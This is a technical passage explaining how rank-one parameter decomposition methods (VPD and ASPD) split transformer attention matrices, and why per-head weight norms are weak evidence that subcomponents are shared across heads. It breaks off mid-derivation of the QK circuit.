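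VPD treats $W_Q$ as one 768 by 768 matrix and ignores the boundaries between heads. Suppose a layer had only two heads, each two dimensions wide, and a query subcomponent had the writing vector (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.2). If the dot product of its reading vector with a token's input were 2, the subcomponent would add (1.8, 0) to the first head's query and (0.8, 0.4) to the second head's. Key and value subcomponents work the same way. $W_O$ takes the stacked results of all heads as its input, so its reading vectors have a block for each head and its writing vectors point into the residual stream.

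Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the whole matrix, which allows a subcomponent to span heads but doesn't force it to, since its block for any head can be zero. If they had decomposed each head's slice separately, every subcomponent would lie in one head by construction.

### Why not singular value decomposition?

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. It also works on the whole of $W_Q$, so its parts can span heads. But it depends only on the weights, and it requires the reading vectors and the writing vectors to be orthogonal within each set, which there is no reason to expect of a model's computations.

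A matrix might do two jobs, reading feature 1 along a unit vector $v_1$ and writing $a$, and reading feature 2 along a unit vector $v_2$ and writing $b$. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular unit vectors, but the reading vectors overlap, with $v_1 \cdot v_2 = 0.6$. The SVD of $a v_1^\top + b v_2^\top$ then has one part that reads along $v_1 + v_2$ and writes along $a + b$, and another that reads along $v_1 - v_2$ and writes along $a - b$. Both parts respond to both features, so neither corresponds to one of the jobs. If the jobs are needed on different tokens, VPD should favor keeping them apart, because it can then mark only one as needed at each token.

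VPD can also use more parts than SVD, which gives at most 768 for a 768 by 768 matrix. This matters if the model represents more features than it has dimensions, since 1,000 reading directions cannot all be at right angles in a 768-dimensional space. Bushnaq and colleagues liken VPD to an SVD that allows these extra parts and groups weights by their effect on the model's later computation. A drawback of VPD is that its result depends on the training text and on how heavily the training penalises each kind of error, whereas SVD depends only on the matrix.

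### Causal importance and the permitted masks

For every subcomponent at every token, VPD estimates a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means the model needs the subcomponent at that token, and 0 means that removing it, fully or partly, doesn't change the output.

A second neural network, a transformer with eight layers and 2,048 dimensions, produces these estimates from the activations that enter each of the 24 decomposed matrices. Its dimensions imply roughly 540 million weights, compared with 67 million in the model being decomposed. Unlike that model, it can use later tokens. This makes sense for attention, because a key affects the output only if the same position or a later one attends to it.

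The importance value sets limits on a mask $m_c$, the number by which VPD multiplies the subcomponent when it tests the decomposition:

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\, r_c , \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1 .$$

If $g_c = 1$, the mask is 1 whatever $r_c$ is, and the subcomponent stays at full strength. If $g_c = 0.3$, the mask can lie anywhere between 0.3 and 1, and if $g_c = 0$, anywhere between 0 and 1. The remainder $\Delta$ always has importance 0. Ideally, the model's output stays nearly the same under every allowed combination of masks.

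This is much stricter than removing all the unimportant subcomponents at once. Two subcomponents may cancel each other out, so that removing both does no harm but removing only one does. Under the stricter rule, both are important.

The earlier example of heads A and B, where later layers needed a total between 1 and 2.5, shows how the rule treats other relationships. Suppose each head's contribution comes from its own subcomponent. If each contributes 0.6, neither subcomponent can have importance 0, because removing either one leaves only 0.6. The same is true if A contributes 3.0 and B corrects it by −1.0, because the total is −1.0 without A and 3.0 without B. The importances can still be somewhat below 1. In the second case, an importance of 0.5 for B is enough to keep the total from rising above 2.5. But if each head contributes 1.2, A can have importance 1 and B importance 0, because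 the total stays between 1.2 and 2.4 however much of B's subcomponent is removed. Swapping the two importances would work equally well.

Causal importance does not reliably detect redundancy. A subcomponent with an importance of 0 may still contribute to the output as a spare copy, and one with an importance of 1 may be removable as long as its copy remains.

### Why the masks must work in any combination

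Bushnaq and colleagues justify the strict rule with a deliberately useless decomposition. It has a separate component for each training input, which reproduces the model's output on that input and is marked as important only there. One last component makes the sum equal the original weights. Keeping only the important component reproduces the model perfectly on every training input, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. The strict rule excludes it because the masks may also switch on components made for other inputs, which would ruin the output.

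The same rule makes VPD less likely to replace one general subcomponent with many narrow versions of it, because the output becomes too large if several are switched on together.

VPD can't test every combination of thousands of subcomponents, so it samples them in two ways. For random masks, it draws each $r_c$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and applies the masks to a random selection of the weight matrices. For adversarial masks, it adjusts the $r_c$ by gradient ascent, taking small steps in the direction that most increases the difference from the original output. Training takes three such steps per batch of text and starts each batch with the values from the previous one.

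Random masks alone are not enough, because the average error can be low even when rare combinations do serious damage. Bushnaq and colleagues found this weakness in decompositions trained without adversarial masks.

### The five losses

During training, VPD adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | What it measures | Purpose |
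|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in output under the most damaging masks found | Make the unimportant subcomponents removable even in bad combinations |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in output under random masks | Keep typical combinations accurate and prevent training from stalling early |
| Importance minimality | Total causal importance, with each value raised to a power $p$ | Use few subcomponents at each token |
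| Frequency minimality | How often each subcomponent is important, with an extra penalty for frequent use | Separate unrelated jobs |
| Delta-L2 | Size of the remainder $\Delta$ | Make the subcomponents add up to the original matrix |

The power $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, an importance of 0.1 adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to the minimality loss, which makes training easier. By the end it adds about 0.4, so keeping many subcomponents slightly important adds a lot to the loss.

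Frequency minimality favors separating unrelated computations that could fit in one rank-one subcomponent. For example, two computations that read different directions but write along the same vector sum to a rank-one matrix, so VPD could represent them as one subcomponent. Splitting them would not reduce total importance if they are never important on the same token. The frequency loss therefore grows slightly faster than the number of tokens $n$ on which a subcomponent is important, roughly as $n \log_2(1+n)$. The penalty is about 4,480 for one subcomponent that is important on 500 tokens, but about 3,990 in total for two that are important on 250 each.

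The penalty doesn't always work. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether $v_c \cdot x$ was strongly positive or strongly negative.

None of the five losses refers to heads, but importance minimality can still favour subcomponents that span them. If two heads read the same direction $v$ at the same tokens and write $a$ and $b$ into their own queries, VPD could use one subcomponent per head or a single one with the writing vector $(a, b)$. Both options give the same weights, but the single subcomponent adds half as much to the importance minimality loss.

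A query subcomponent can span several heads because they need the same input at the same time, even if they use it for unrelated purposes. For example, at the word "is", one head might attend to the subject and another to the last comma, and a single query subcomponent could serve both.

Two heads can also contribute to one result while reading different directions, in which case no single subcomponent can cover both. A further step in VPD groups subcomponents into larger components by how often they are important at the same token position, but it can miss computations that involve several positions, such as an induction head whose query and key subcomponents act on different tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the grouping, because most subcomponents were interpretable without it.

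### Earlier parameter decomposition

VPD builds on two methods from 2025. One of them, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), introduced the idea of finding sparsely used components that add up to a network's weights. Each component was as large as the whole network, so a decomposition into 1,000 components needed about 1,000 times the network's memory.

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) reduced the compute this requires by splitting individual matrices into rank-one subcomponents. It also used random masks and a learned estimate of causal importance. Researchers tested APD and SPD mainly on toy models whose mechanisms they knew. Later work used SPD to find induction heads in a small transformer trained on an artificial induction task, and applied it to a single layer of the language model GPT-2 small.

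VPD's main additions are the adversarial masks and the frequency penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues also fixed a flaw in SPD that let masks become negative. Negative masks made training unstable, and most of SPD's spurious splitting of subcomponents disappeared once they were removed.

### What VPD found in the four-layer model

The model has 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings. It was small enough for Bushnaq and colleagues to decompose all 24 weight matrices in its attention and MLP layers. They gave VPD 38,912 subcomponents and counted a subcomponent as in use if its average causal importance was above one millionth.

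| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Average number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| Whole model | 9,972 | 205.0 |

At a typical token, the model therefore needs about 2% of the subcomponents that are in use. The number in use doesn't seem to depend on how many subcomponents VPD has available. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 in separate runs with half, one, two and four times the original number available, though these runs used a different threshold for counting a subcomponent as in use. Transcoders, which imitate MLP layers with a large set of learned features, used more features whenever they had more available. VPD's stable count is evidence that it isn't simply dividing the weights as finely as it can.

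Most of the attention analysis concerns layer 1, the second layer. Its attention matrices use 15 query, 48 key, 226 value and 97 output subcomponents. Most of the query and key subcomponents have weight in all six heads. If no query subcomponent were shared, each head would have only two or three. Layer 1 has by far the fewest subcomponents in use, so the findings may not hold in the rest of the model.

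### How faithful the decomposition is

Any conclusion about these subcomponents depends on whether they reproduce the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by leaving out the remainder $\Delta$ and measuring the ordinary prediction loss on new text, where lower is better. To show how large the differences in loss were, they also calculated how much of its training the original model had needed to reach the same loss as the subcomponents.

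| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Share of the original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random permitted masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

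The first two rows show that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. The row for importance above 0 is more relevant to explanations, because it keeps only the roughly 205 subcomponents that VPD identifies as necessary at each token. With only these, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A loss of 2.71 is like choosing among 15 equally likely tokens, and 2.94 is like choosing among 19. The selected subcomponents preserve much of the model's behaviour but miss some of what it learned.

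Training directly on the importance values as masks would have given VPD almost perfect results on this test, but it would also have allowed the kind of lookup table described above. The adversarial test is harder to pass this way. Each evaluation runs a new search for the most damaging permitted masks, with one setting per subcomponent shared across a batch of 128 text sequences. The table shows the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original model's, which is zero when they are identical.

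| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

A model that gave each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the results at 160 and 320 steps are far worse than random guessing. The wrong combination of subcomponents that VPD classifies as unimportant can ruin the model's predictions.

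Some results based on the subcomponents still hold. Subtracting $u_c v_c^\top$ from a weight matrix changes the real model, so if this reduces attention to the previous token in four heads, that is a fact about the model, however poor the rest of the decomposition is. But concluding that the subcomponent is one of the model's own mechanisms relies on the decomposition as a whole. So does any claim that only the listed subcomponents are involved, since the low importance of the others holds for typical masks but not for all permitted ones.

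Faithfulness also matters when combining explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model on one sentence and a different set explains it on another, the two sets together should ideally explain it on both. A decomposition that satisfied the strict rule on masks would guarantee this. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

### How much robustness is enough?

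Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every possible combination of masks. They base this on theoretical models that hold more circuits than neurons, where each inactive circuit adds a little noise to the output. This noise is harmless because it mostly cancels.

Suppose 100 inactive subcomponents each affect the same logit, half by 0.1 and half by −0.1, so that their total contribution is 0. Random masks typically move the total by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes only the negative contributions moves it by 5, which could change the prediction. If we required robustness to this adversary, we would have to call all 100 important, although the model makes no real use of them.

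Bushnaq and colleagues instead suggest a practical standard, that a decomposition should be robust to the changes people are likely to make. For example, if someone removes the subcomponents that are important only in texts about biology, the model should still behave normally on other texts. Such a removal is unlikely to match the noise on some unrelated input by chance. They admit they have no fully satisfactory answer to how much robustness this requires.

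The argument explains why some failures are acceptable, but it is a less convincing defence of the result at 320 steps. The evaluation used the same settings for all 128 sequences so that the adversary couldn't adapt to the noise in one of them. Damage across a whole batch is therefore more likely to reflect a systematic flaw. Bushnaq and colleagues themselves expect that much greater robustness is possible.

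The test may also be too strict because it masks each subcomponent separately, even if two belong to one mechanism and would never be removed separately in practice. Nobody yet knows how much of the measured damage comes from splitting such pairs.

### A method based on activations

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposes activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), an alternative that also works on larger models. ASPD uses rank-one parts too, but connects each one to a feature of the model's activations.

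In ASPD, a single encoder maps the residual stream to a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Each feature has one matching part in the weight matrix, which is active exactly when the feature is present. The features are trained to reproduce the residual stream, and the active parts to reproduce the matrix's output. ASPD can therefore learn from each matrix directly, whereas VPD evaluates its subcomponents by the model's final predictions.

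ASPD splits each query, key, value and output matrix as a whole rather than head by head, so a part can span heads, as in VPD. Cao and colleagues applied it to all of these matrices in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and used 6,144 parts per matrix. They looked at individual heads only after training, by cutting the vectors into blocks.

Cao and colleagues didn't use this to test whether heads share computations. In their main case study, they looked for parts that explained the roles earlier researchers had given each head in a known circuit. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". In one induction head, for example, they found a query part that responds to names and a key part that responds to tokens following names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern.

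In the behavioural tests used to find a particular head's output parts, a part qualified if at least 25% of its squared reading weight was in that head, so the same part could qualify for up to four heads. After a query and key pair was removed, the attention pattern was recomputed only for the head under study, so the effect on neighbouring heads is unknown. ASPD can find parts that span heads, but these results don't show how often such parts carry out a shared computation.

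The two methods also differ in what it means to remove a part. ASPD doesn't require its parts to add up to the original matrix, and it doesn't test them with masks during training. Subtracting an ASPD part from the weights still changes the model, but it doesn't necessarily remove a term from an exact sum. The subtraction also affects every token, while ASPD switches a part off at most tokens when it reconstructs the output.

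Reproducing a matrix's output isn't quite the same as explaining its effect. If part of a query raises all of that query's scores equally, the softmax cancels it out. ASPD still has to reproduce that part, whereas VPD can treat it as unimportant.

### Comparing the two on larger models

Cao and colleagues report that VPD performs poorly on larger models. They decomposed one matrix from each of three models and used a language model to judge how interpretable the parts were. The language model was given four texts on which a part was active and one chosen from those on which a different part was active, and had to identify the odd one out. Guessing gives a score of 0.20.

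| Matrix | ASPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Ignoring very low importance values, as Bushnaq and colleagues do in their tests, raised VPD's score to 0.53 on GPT-2 small but only to 0.22 and 0.26 on the other two. VPD's parts were also no better than randomly chosen parts for making targeted changes to Qwen-3-8B.

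These results show that VPD doesn't yet transfer easily to larger models, but not that it can't work there. Cao and colleagues gave VPD 36,864 subcomponents for a single matrix in each of the larger models, nearly as many as Bushnaq and colleagues used for all 24 matrices in their model. Bushnaq and colleagues advise against using many more subcomponents than needed, but nobody knows how many these models need. Cao and colleagues also used the same sparsity penalty for all three models, although it usually needs careful tuning. When they tried a version of VPD that adjusts the penalty automatically, it scored no better.

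The comparison also leaves out VPD's main aim. Even if a part responds to a recognisable kind of text, the other parts can't necessarily be removed in any combination, and Cao and colleagues didn't test ASPD with adversarial masks. They still see value in VPD's ablation losses, partly because these losses discourage splitting one mechanism into many narrow parts. Their decomposition of GPT-2 small contains many parts for "token following a name", and they suspect that some of them may come from such splitting.

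## What the norm of a part in each head shows

The simplest way to look for shared subcomponents is to measure how much of each one lies in each head. This measure, the per-head norm, needs only the weights and gives one number per head for each subcomponent. It is easy to misread, because a subcomponent can be large in several heads that don't share any computation.

### Cutting a subcomponent into slices

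A query, key or value subcomponent $u_c v_c^\top$ has a writing vector of 768 entries, 128 for each head. If $u_c^h$ is the slice that belongs to head $h$, the per-head norm is

$$n_c^h = \|u_c^h\|\,\|v_c\| ,$$

where the bars stand for the ordinary length of a vector. Output subcomponents read from the heads and write to the residual stream, so for them we cut the reading vector instead, and the norm is $\|v_c^h\|\,\|u_c\|$.

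The formula includes the length of the uncut vector, $v_c$, because the subcomponent depends only on the product of the two vectors. Doubling $u_c$ and halving $v_c$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged but doubles every slice of $u_c$.

The slices occupy separate coordinates, so by Pythagoras' theorem their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole vector:

$$\sum_h (n_c^h)^2 = \|v_c\|^2 \sum_h \|u_c^h\|^2 = \|u_c\|^2\,\|v_c\|^2 .$$

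Each head therefore has a share of the subcomponent's squared norm, and the shares sum to 100%. The two-head example in the previous section has the writing vector (0.9, 0, 0.4, 0.2). If its reading vector has length 1, the per-head norms are 0.90 and 0.45, their squares are 0.81 and 0.20, and the shares are 80% and 20%.

Unsquared norms make a subcomponent look more evenly spread across heads than shares of the squared norm do. For example, if one head has 95% of the squared norm and five others have 1% each, the norm in each of the five is still about a tenth of the norm in the first.

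The norm also limits how much a subcomponent can contribute to a head. At a token with input $x$, a query subcomponent adds $(v_c \cdot x)\,u_c^h$ to the head's query, a vector whose length is at most $n_c^h \|x\|$. If the slice is exactly zero, the subcomponent can't affect that head's queries. This is the only firm conclusion the norm allows by itself, and it rarely applies because trained weights are hardly ever exactly zero.

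### The norms in layer 1

Most query and key subcomponents in layer 1 of the four-layer model have weight in all six heads, and Bushnaq and colleagues found none that lies in one head alone. The value and output subcomponents look similarly spread across heads, although many of them respond to quite specific text. One value subcomponent responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to words for a position in time, such as "December".

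However, a subcomponent's norm in a head can be nonzero but negligible. The largest query subcomponent in the layer, number 316, and the largest key subcomponent, number 329, both have their biggest slice in head 1 (counting from 0), the head that attends most to the previous token, and substantial slices in other heads. Query subcomponent 308, which responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", lies mainly in head 3 and secondarily in head 5, with negligible norm elsewhere. The number of heads with nonzero norm could therefore be the same for 308 and 316, even though 308 is practically confined to two heads.

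Bushnaq and colleagues call such norms weak evidence and describe the overall pattern as "only indirect evidence of distributed computations". They say one would have to understand the computations themselves to confirm that they are distributed.

### What a random vector looks like

Suppose the 768 entries of a writing vector were independent random draws from the same normal distribution. Each head would then have on average one sixth of the squared norm, or 16.7%. The share of a 128-entry slice follows a beta distribution with parameters 64 and 320, whose standard deviation is

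$$\sqrt{\frac{64 \cdot 320}{384^2 \cdot 385}} \approx 0.019 ,$$

or about 2 percentage points. In 95% of cases, a given head's share would be between 13% and 20%.

A vector with no structure is therefore spread almost evenly over all six heads. A subcomponent that does one job across all six heads might look the same, so an even spread hardly helps to distinguish the two.

An uneven spread is more informative than an even one, which could arise by chance. A subcomponent with 80% of its squared norm in one head would be more than 30 standard deviations from the random average. So the concentration of subcomponent 308 in two heads needs an explanation.

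The one-sixth baseline assumes that the heads' query matrices are equally large. If one head's matrix has twice the norm of each of the others, a random reading vector sends four times as much squared length into that head as into any other. Its expected share is then 4/9, or 44%, and each other head's is 11%. A share of 16.7% in the larger head would therefore be surprisingly low. A fair comparison should use the sizes of the heads' actual matrices. Similarly, when Bushnaq and colleagues compare what different heads read and write, they measure the overlap against that of random matrices weighted by the same data.

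The norms in layer 1 count against the idea that every subcomponent belongs to a single head, since VPD could have found such subcomponents. But VPD is biased toward merging slices that read the same direction, so a subcomponent spread across heads may reflect only a shared input.

A subcomponent's spread over the heads can also depend on the training run that produced the decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model several times from different random starting points and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. The cosine similarity between matched writing vectors averaged 0.48, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Before the decompositions were trained, the best matches averaged 0.13. At a similarity of 0.48, only about 23% of a vector's squared length lies along its match, so the two can be spread very differently over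 the heads. The per-head norms describe one decomposition of the layer, and Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that many different decompositions are equally faithful.

### Rescaling one head without changing the model

A more basic problem is that the norms can change without changing what the model computes. Suppose a layer has two heads, A and B, and a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent each have a slice of length 1 in both heads. Multiplying head A's whole query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 leaves every attention score the same, as with the doubling and halving in the first section.

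| Share of squared norm | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Query subcomponent before | 50% | 50% |
| Query subcomponent after | 99% | 1% |
| Key subcomponent before | 50% | 50% |
| Key subcomponent after | 1% | 99% |

The model gives the same output on every input before and after the rescaling, but someone who saw only the rescaled weights might conclude that the query subcomponent belongs to head A and the key subcomponent to head B.

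Multiplying by a number is only the simplest case. Karbevski and Mijoski (2026), in *W_K, W_V is Probably All You Need*, prove that the same holds for any invertible 128 by 128 matrix $M_h$, with a separate choice for each head. If we replace $W_Q^h$ by $M_h W_Q^h$ and $W_K^h$ by $(M_h^\top)^{-1} W_K^h$, the QK circuit becomes

$$\left(M_h W_Q^h\right)^\top (M_h^\top)^{-1} W_K^h = W_Q^{h\top} M_h^\top (M_h^\top)^{-1} W_K^h = W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h ,$$

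which is what it was before. Each head has $128^2 = 16{,}384$ free numbers of this kind. A general $M_h$ can stretch some directions of the query space and shrink others, so it can also change which of two subcomponents has the larger slice within one head.

RoPE removes most of this freedom. It divides a head's 128 dimensions into 64 planes and rotates each plane at its own speed as the distance between tokens grows. The rotation $R_\tau$ sits between the query and key matrices in the score, so the factors cancel only if

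$$M_h^\top R_\tau (M_h^\top)^{-1} = R_\tau$$

at every offset $\tau$. As *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives, this leaves only changes that rotate and scale each plane separately. They amount to one angle and one scale factor per plane, or 128 free numbers per head instead of 16,384. Multiplying the whole query matrix by 10 is still allowed, since it scales every plane equally. The example in the table therefore also applies to the model of Bushnaq and colleagues.

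Similarly, replacing the value matrix $W_V^h$ by $M_h W_V^h$ and the output matrix $W_O^h$ by $W_O^h M_h^{-1}$ leaves the OV circuit unchanged. RoPE doesn't rotate values, so here $M_h$ can be any invertible matrix, as *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) confirms. Multiplying one head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 would therefore shift the shares of all value subcomponents towards that head, and those of all output subcomponents away from it.

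VPD's tests wouldn't show which version of the query and key matrices is the natural one. If we apply $M_h$ to the slices of every query subcomponent and to the remainder, and apply the inverse change to the keys, the model's output stays the same under every combination of masks. The causal importances can also stay the same, so only the small penalty on the size of the remainder would differ.

### How far trained models are from balance

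The tenfold rescaling is extreme, and training is unlikely to produce it. Most language models are trained with weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero and so favours a small sum of squared weights. If a head's query and key matrices both have norm 1, the sum of their squares is 2. After the rescaling it is 100.01, though the attention scores are the same. The sum is smallest when the rescaling gives the two matrices equal norms. Karbevski and Mijoski therefore say that weight decay partly determines which of the equivalent versions training produces. Bushnaq and colleagues' model was trained with a weight decay of 0.1, a common value.

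In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) measured how unbalanced the paired matrices are in eight public models, all text encoders or image classifiers. Balancing them took factors between 0.837 and 1.077. If two heads in one layer were at opposite ends of this range, balancing them would change a subcomponent's shares from 50% and 50% to about 62% and 38%. A shift of this size could change which head has the larger share, but it could not make a subcomponent that lies almost wholly in one head look evenly spread. Scale alone is therefore unlikely to explain why subcomponent 308 is concentrated in two heads, although nobody has published the balancing factors for that model.

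Kim focused mainly on another measure that depends on scale, the size of the gradient, which researchers use to decide which heads they can remove from a model. When the query matrix grows by a factor of 10, its gradient shrinks by the same factor. Kim rescaled heads in 66 tests on text classifiers and checked that the predictions stayed the same. In the median test, only one of the three heads with the largest gradients was still in the top three after rescaling.

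In one sentiment classifier, Kim deleted the 22 heads with the smallest gradients, once with the original weights and once with the rescaled ones. The two selections differed in four heads. One of the resulting models was right 95% of the time and the other 51%, which is close to guessing. These tests show that a ranking of heads can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. They don't show how often weight norms mislead in practice, because they used deliberately chosen factors and measured gradients rather than weight norms.

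### Measures that survive rescaling

One remedy is to combine quantities whose scaling factors cancel. For example, Kim multiplies the norm of a block of weights by the norm of its gradient. For subcomponents, one could multiply the norms of a query slice and a key slice in the same head. Neither product changes if a whole head is scaled by a single number, but the product of two slice norms can still change if the planes are scaled by different amounts.

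A more robust option is to measure a subcomponent's contribution to the whole QK circuit. In head $h$, a query subcomponent contributes the matrix $v_c\,(u_c^h)^\top W_K^h$, which has the norm

$$\|v_c\|\,\|W_K^{h\top} u_c^h\| .$$

This norm combines the query slice with the head's whole key matrix. In the two-head example, the slice becomes ten times as long and the key matrix one tenth as large, so the result doesn't change. With RoPE, the formula must include the rotation between the query and the keys, so it gives one value for each position offset. For a value subcomponent, the corresponding norm is $\|v_c\|\,\|W_O^h u_c^h\|$.

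| Measure | After scaling a whole head by one number | After any permitted change |
|---|---|---|
| Per-head norm | Changes | Changes |
| Query slice norm times key slice norm | Same | Can change |
| Per-head norm after full balancing | Same | Same |
| Dot product of a query slice and a key slice | Same | Same |
| Norm of a contribution to the QK or OV circuit | Same | Same |
| Attention patterns and what heads write | Same | Same |
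| Change in the model's output after an ablation | Same | Same |

Full balancing chooses the version of a head with the smallest sum of squared weights among all equivalent versions. In a model with RoPE, this requires one scale factor for each of the 64 planes, so that the query and key weights in every plane have equal norms. The only remaining freedom is to rotate the planes, which doesn't change the length of any slice, so per-head norms have definite values for a given decomposition.

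Even when the norm has a definite value, it may not be useful. When Kim balanced the models first, the original and rescaled versions always led to the same choice of heads, but deleting those heads could still damage the model. Comparing heads also remains difficult, because the same contribution to the scores may matter much more in one head than in another.

### Large slices with little effect

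Even a norm that doesn't depend on scale measures only what a subcomponent could do. A query slice affects attention through its dot product with key slices, so a large query slice has little effect if those dot products are all close to zero.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Query slice | (3, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Key slice | (0, 3) | (0.5, 0) |
| Share of the query subcomponent's squared norm | 97% | 3% |
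| Dot product | 0 | 0.25 |

Head A has nearly all the norm, but the pair affects scores only in head B. With RoPE, slices that are perpendicular at one offset may line up at another, so one would have to check their alignment at every offset.

Query subcomponent 308 shows that a matching key also has to be present in the text. Subcomponent 308 responds strongly to most linking verbs, but Bushnaq and colleagues found that it is usually causally important only after words such as "it", "there" and "here". In "she was", the verb produces a strong response, but the text contains no matching key, so the response makes little difference. The norm of 308 in head 3 is the same whether or not the text contains a matching key.

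A subcomponent with a large norm can also have little effect because inputs hardly ever contain the direction it reads. If its norm is 10 and the input's component along that direction is never more than 0.01, it changes the query by at most 0.1. A subcomponent of norm 1 changes the query by 5 if the input's component along its own reading direction is 5.

A query, key or value subcomponent has one reading vector for all heads, so a weak input shrinks its contribution to every head by the same factor. The shares therefore still correctly describe how its contribution is divided among the heads' queries, keys or values.

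Output subcomponents are different because each slice of the reading vector is multiplied with a different input, the result of its own head. Suppose the slices are (0.8, 0) in head A and (0.6, 0) in head B, which gives A 64% of the squared norm. If head A's result at some token is (0, 2) and head B's is (2, 0), A contributes 0 and B contributes 1.2. At that token the output subcomponent depends entirely on head B, even though B has the smaller share of the squared norm. At another token it may depend entirely on head A.

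Finally, a subcomponent with a large norm in a head may have little effect on later computation. Its value slice can have a large norm and still add almost nothing to the residual stream if the head's output matrix maps its direction to nearly zero. If it does reach the residual stream, later layers may not use the direction it writes to, or another head may cancel it. Measuring the subcomponent's contribution to the OV circuit would detect the first problem, but detecting the other two requires looking at how the rest of the model behaves.

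### Using norms to choose candidates

Norms are still useful for deciding where to look. The query and key subcomponents in use in layer 1 form 720 pairs, each of which could behave differently in six heads and at hundreds of offsets. Bushnaq and colleagues began their study of attention to the previous token with query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329, which have the largest norms of their kind. These two are also the most often causally important, at 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. The researchers then tested the pair by other means and did not use the norms again in their argument.

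Bushnaq and colleagues measured how strongly subcomponent 308 interacts with key subcomponents in each head. The interactions were strongest in heads 3 and 5, the two heads where its norm is also largest. Rescaling a head can't create this match, because the interaction measure multiplies query and key slices together. The match suggests that the norms in this layer are not badly distorted, at least for this subcomponent.

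A search by norm can also miss small slices that matter. Two small slices that match well may matter more than two large ones that don't, as in head B of the example above. Small slices can also matter in a head whose attention is split almost evenly between two tokens. The largest subcomponents are therefore a reasonable place to start looking for examples of sharing, but a poor basis for estimating how common sharing is.

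### The size of a head's output

Some studies use "norm" for a different quantity, the length of the vector $o_i^h$ that a head writes at a given token. This measure goes back to a 2020 paper by Kobayashi and colleagues. It describes a whole head rather than a subcomponent, and it depends on the text as well as the weights.

Output norms, measured after the output matrix, avoid several of the problems above. Rescaling the head doesn't change them, and they reflect where the head attends and whether the input activates it. But they don't measure direction, which matters when several heads write to the same residual stream. If two heads each write a vector of length 1, their sum has length 2 when the vectors agree, about 1.4 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are opposite. Squared output norms therefore don't add up across heads as the squared norms of slices do, and two heads with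 large outputs may be cooperating, doing separate jobs or cancelling each other.

Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, used output norms to choose heads that respond to how story-like a text is, then tested the choice by ablation. Each text had a score based on its characters, its sequence of events and the world it describes. They averaged each head's output norm over the tokens of each text and selected the heads whose averages had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the scores. They chose individual neurons and features of the residual stream in a similar way, using activations instead of output norms.

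They then ablated each selected set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting 394 texts that they hadn't used for the selection. If the set matters especially for stories, the damage should increase with the score. The table shows the correlation between the two.

| Model | Heads selected | Ablating heads | Ablating neurons | Ablating features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2 | About 0 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
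| Gemma-2-2B | 3 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

The two heads in GPT-2 small wrote larger outputs on more story-like texts, but removing them did no more damage to stories than to other texts. In the two larger models, the heads had a selective but weak effect. When Liu and colleagues had those models write stories, removing the selected heads lowered the stories' ratings by 0.09 to 0.20 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for randomly chosen heads.

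The results may be weak because the selected heads react to stories without contributing much to the prediction, or because other heads do the same job. The selection may also have missed the important heads, since a head could respond to a story by changing the direction of its output but not its length. The ablations don't distinguish between these explanations, partly because Liu and colleagues removed each set of heads as a whole.

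## How parts interact within each head

A query subcomponent affects attention only through its dot product with a key, so the smallest piece of an attention rule is a pair of one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent. A pair's strength in each head is better evidence of sharing than the per-head norms, because it depends on whether the two subcomponents' slices in that head match, and at what distance between tokens they match.

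### From the QK circuit to pairs

Let $c$ stand for a query subcomponent and $k$ for a key subcomponent. If we leave out the small remainders, head $h$ has the query matrix $\sum_c u_c^h v_c^\top$ and the key matrix $\sum_k u_k^h v_k^\top$. Multiplying them gives the QK circuit:

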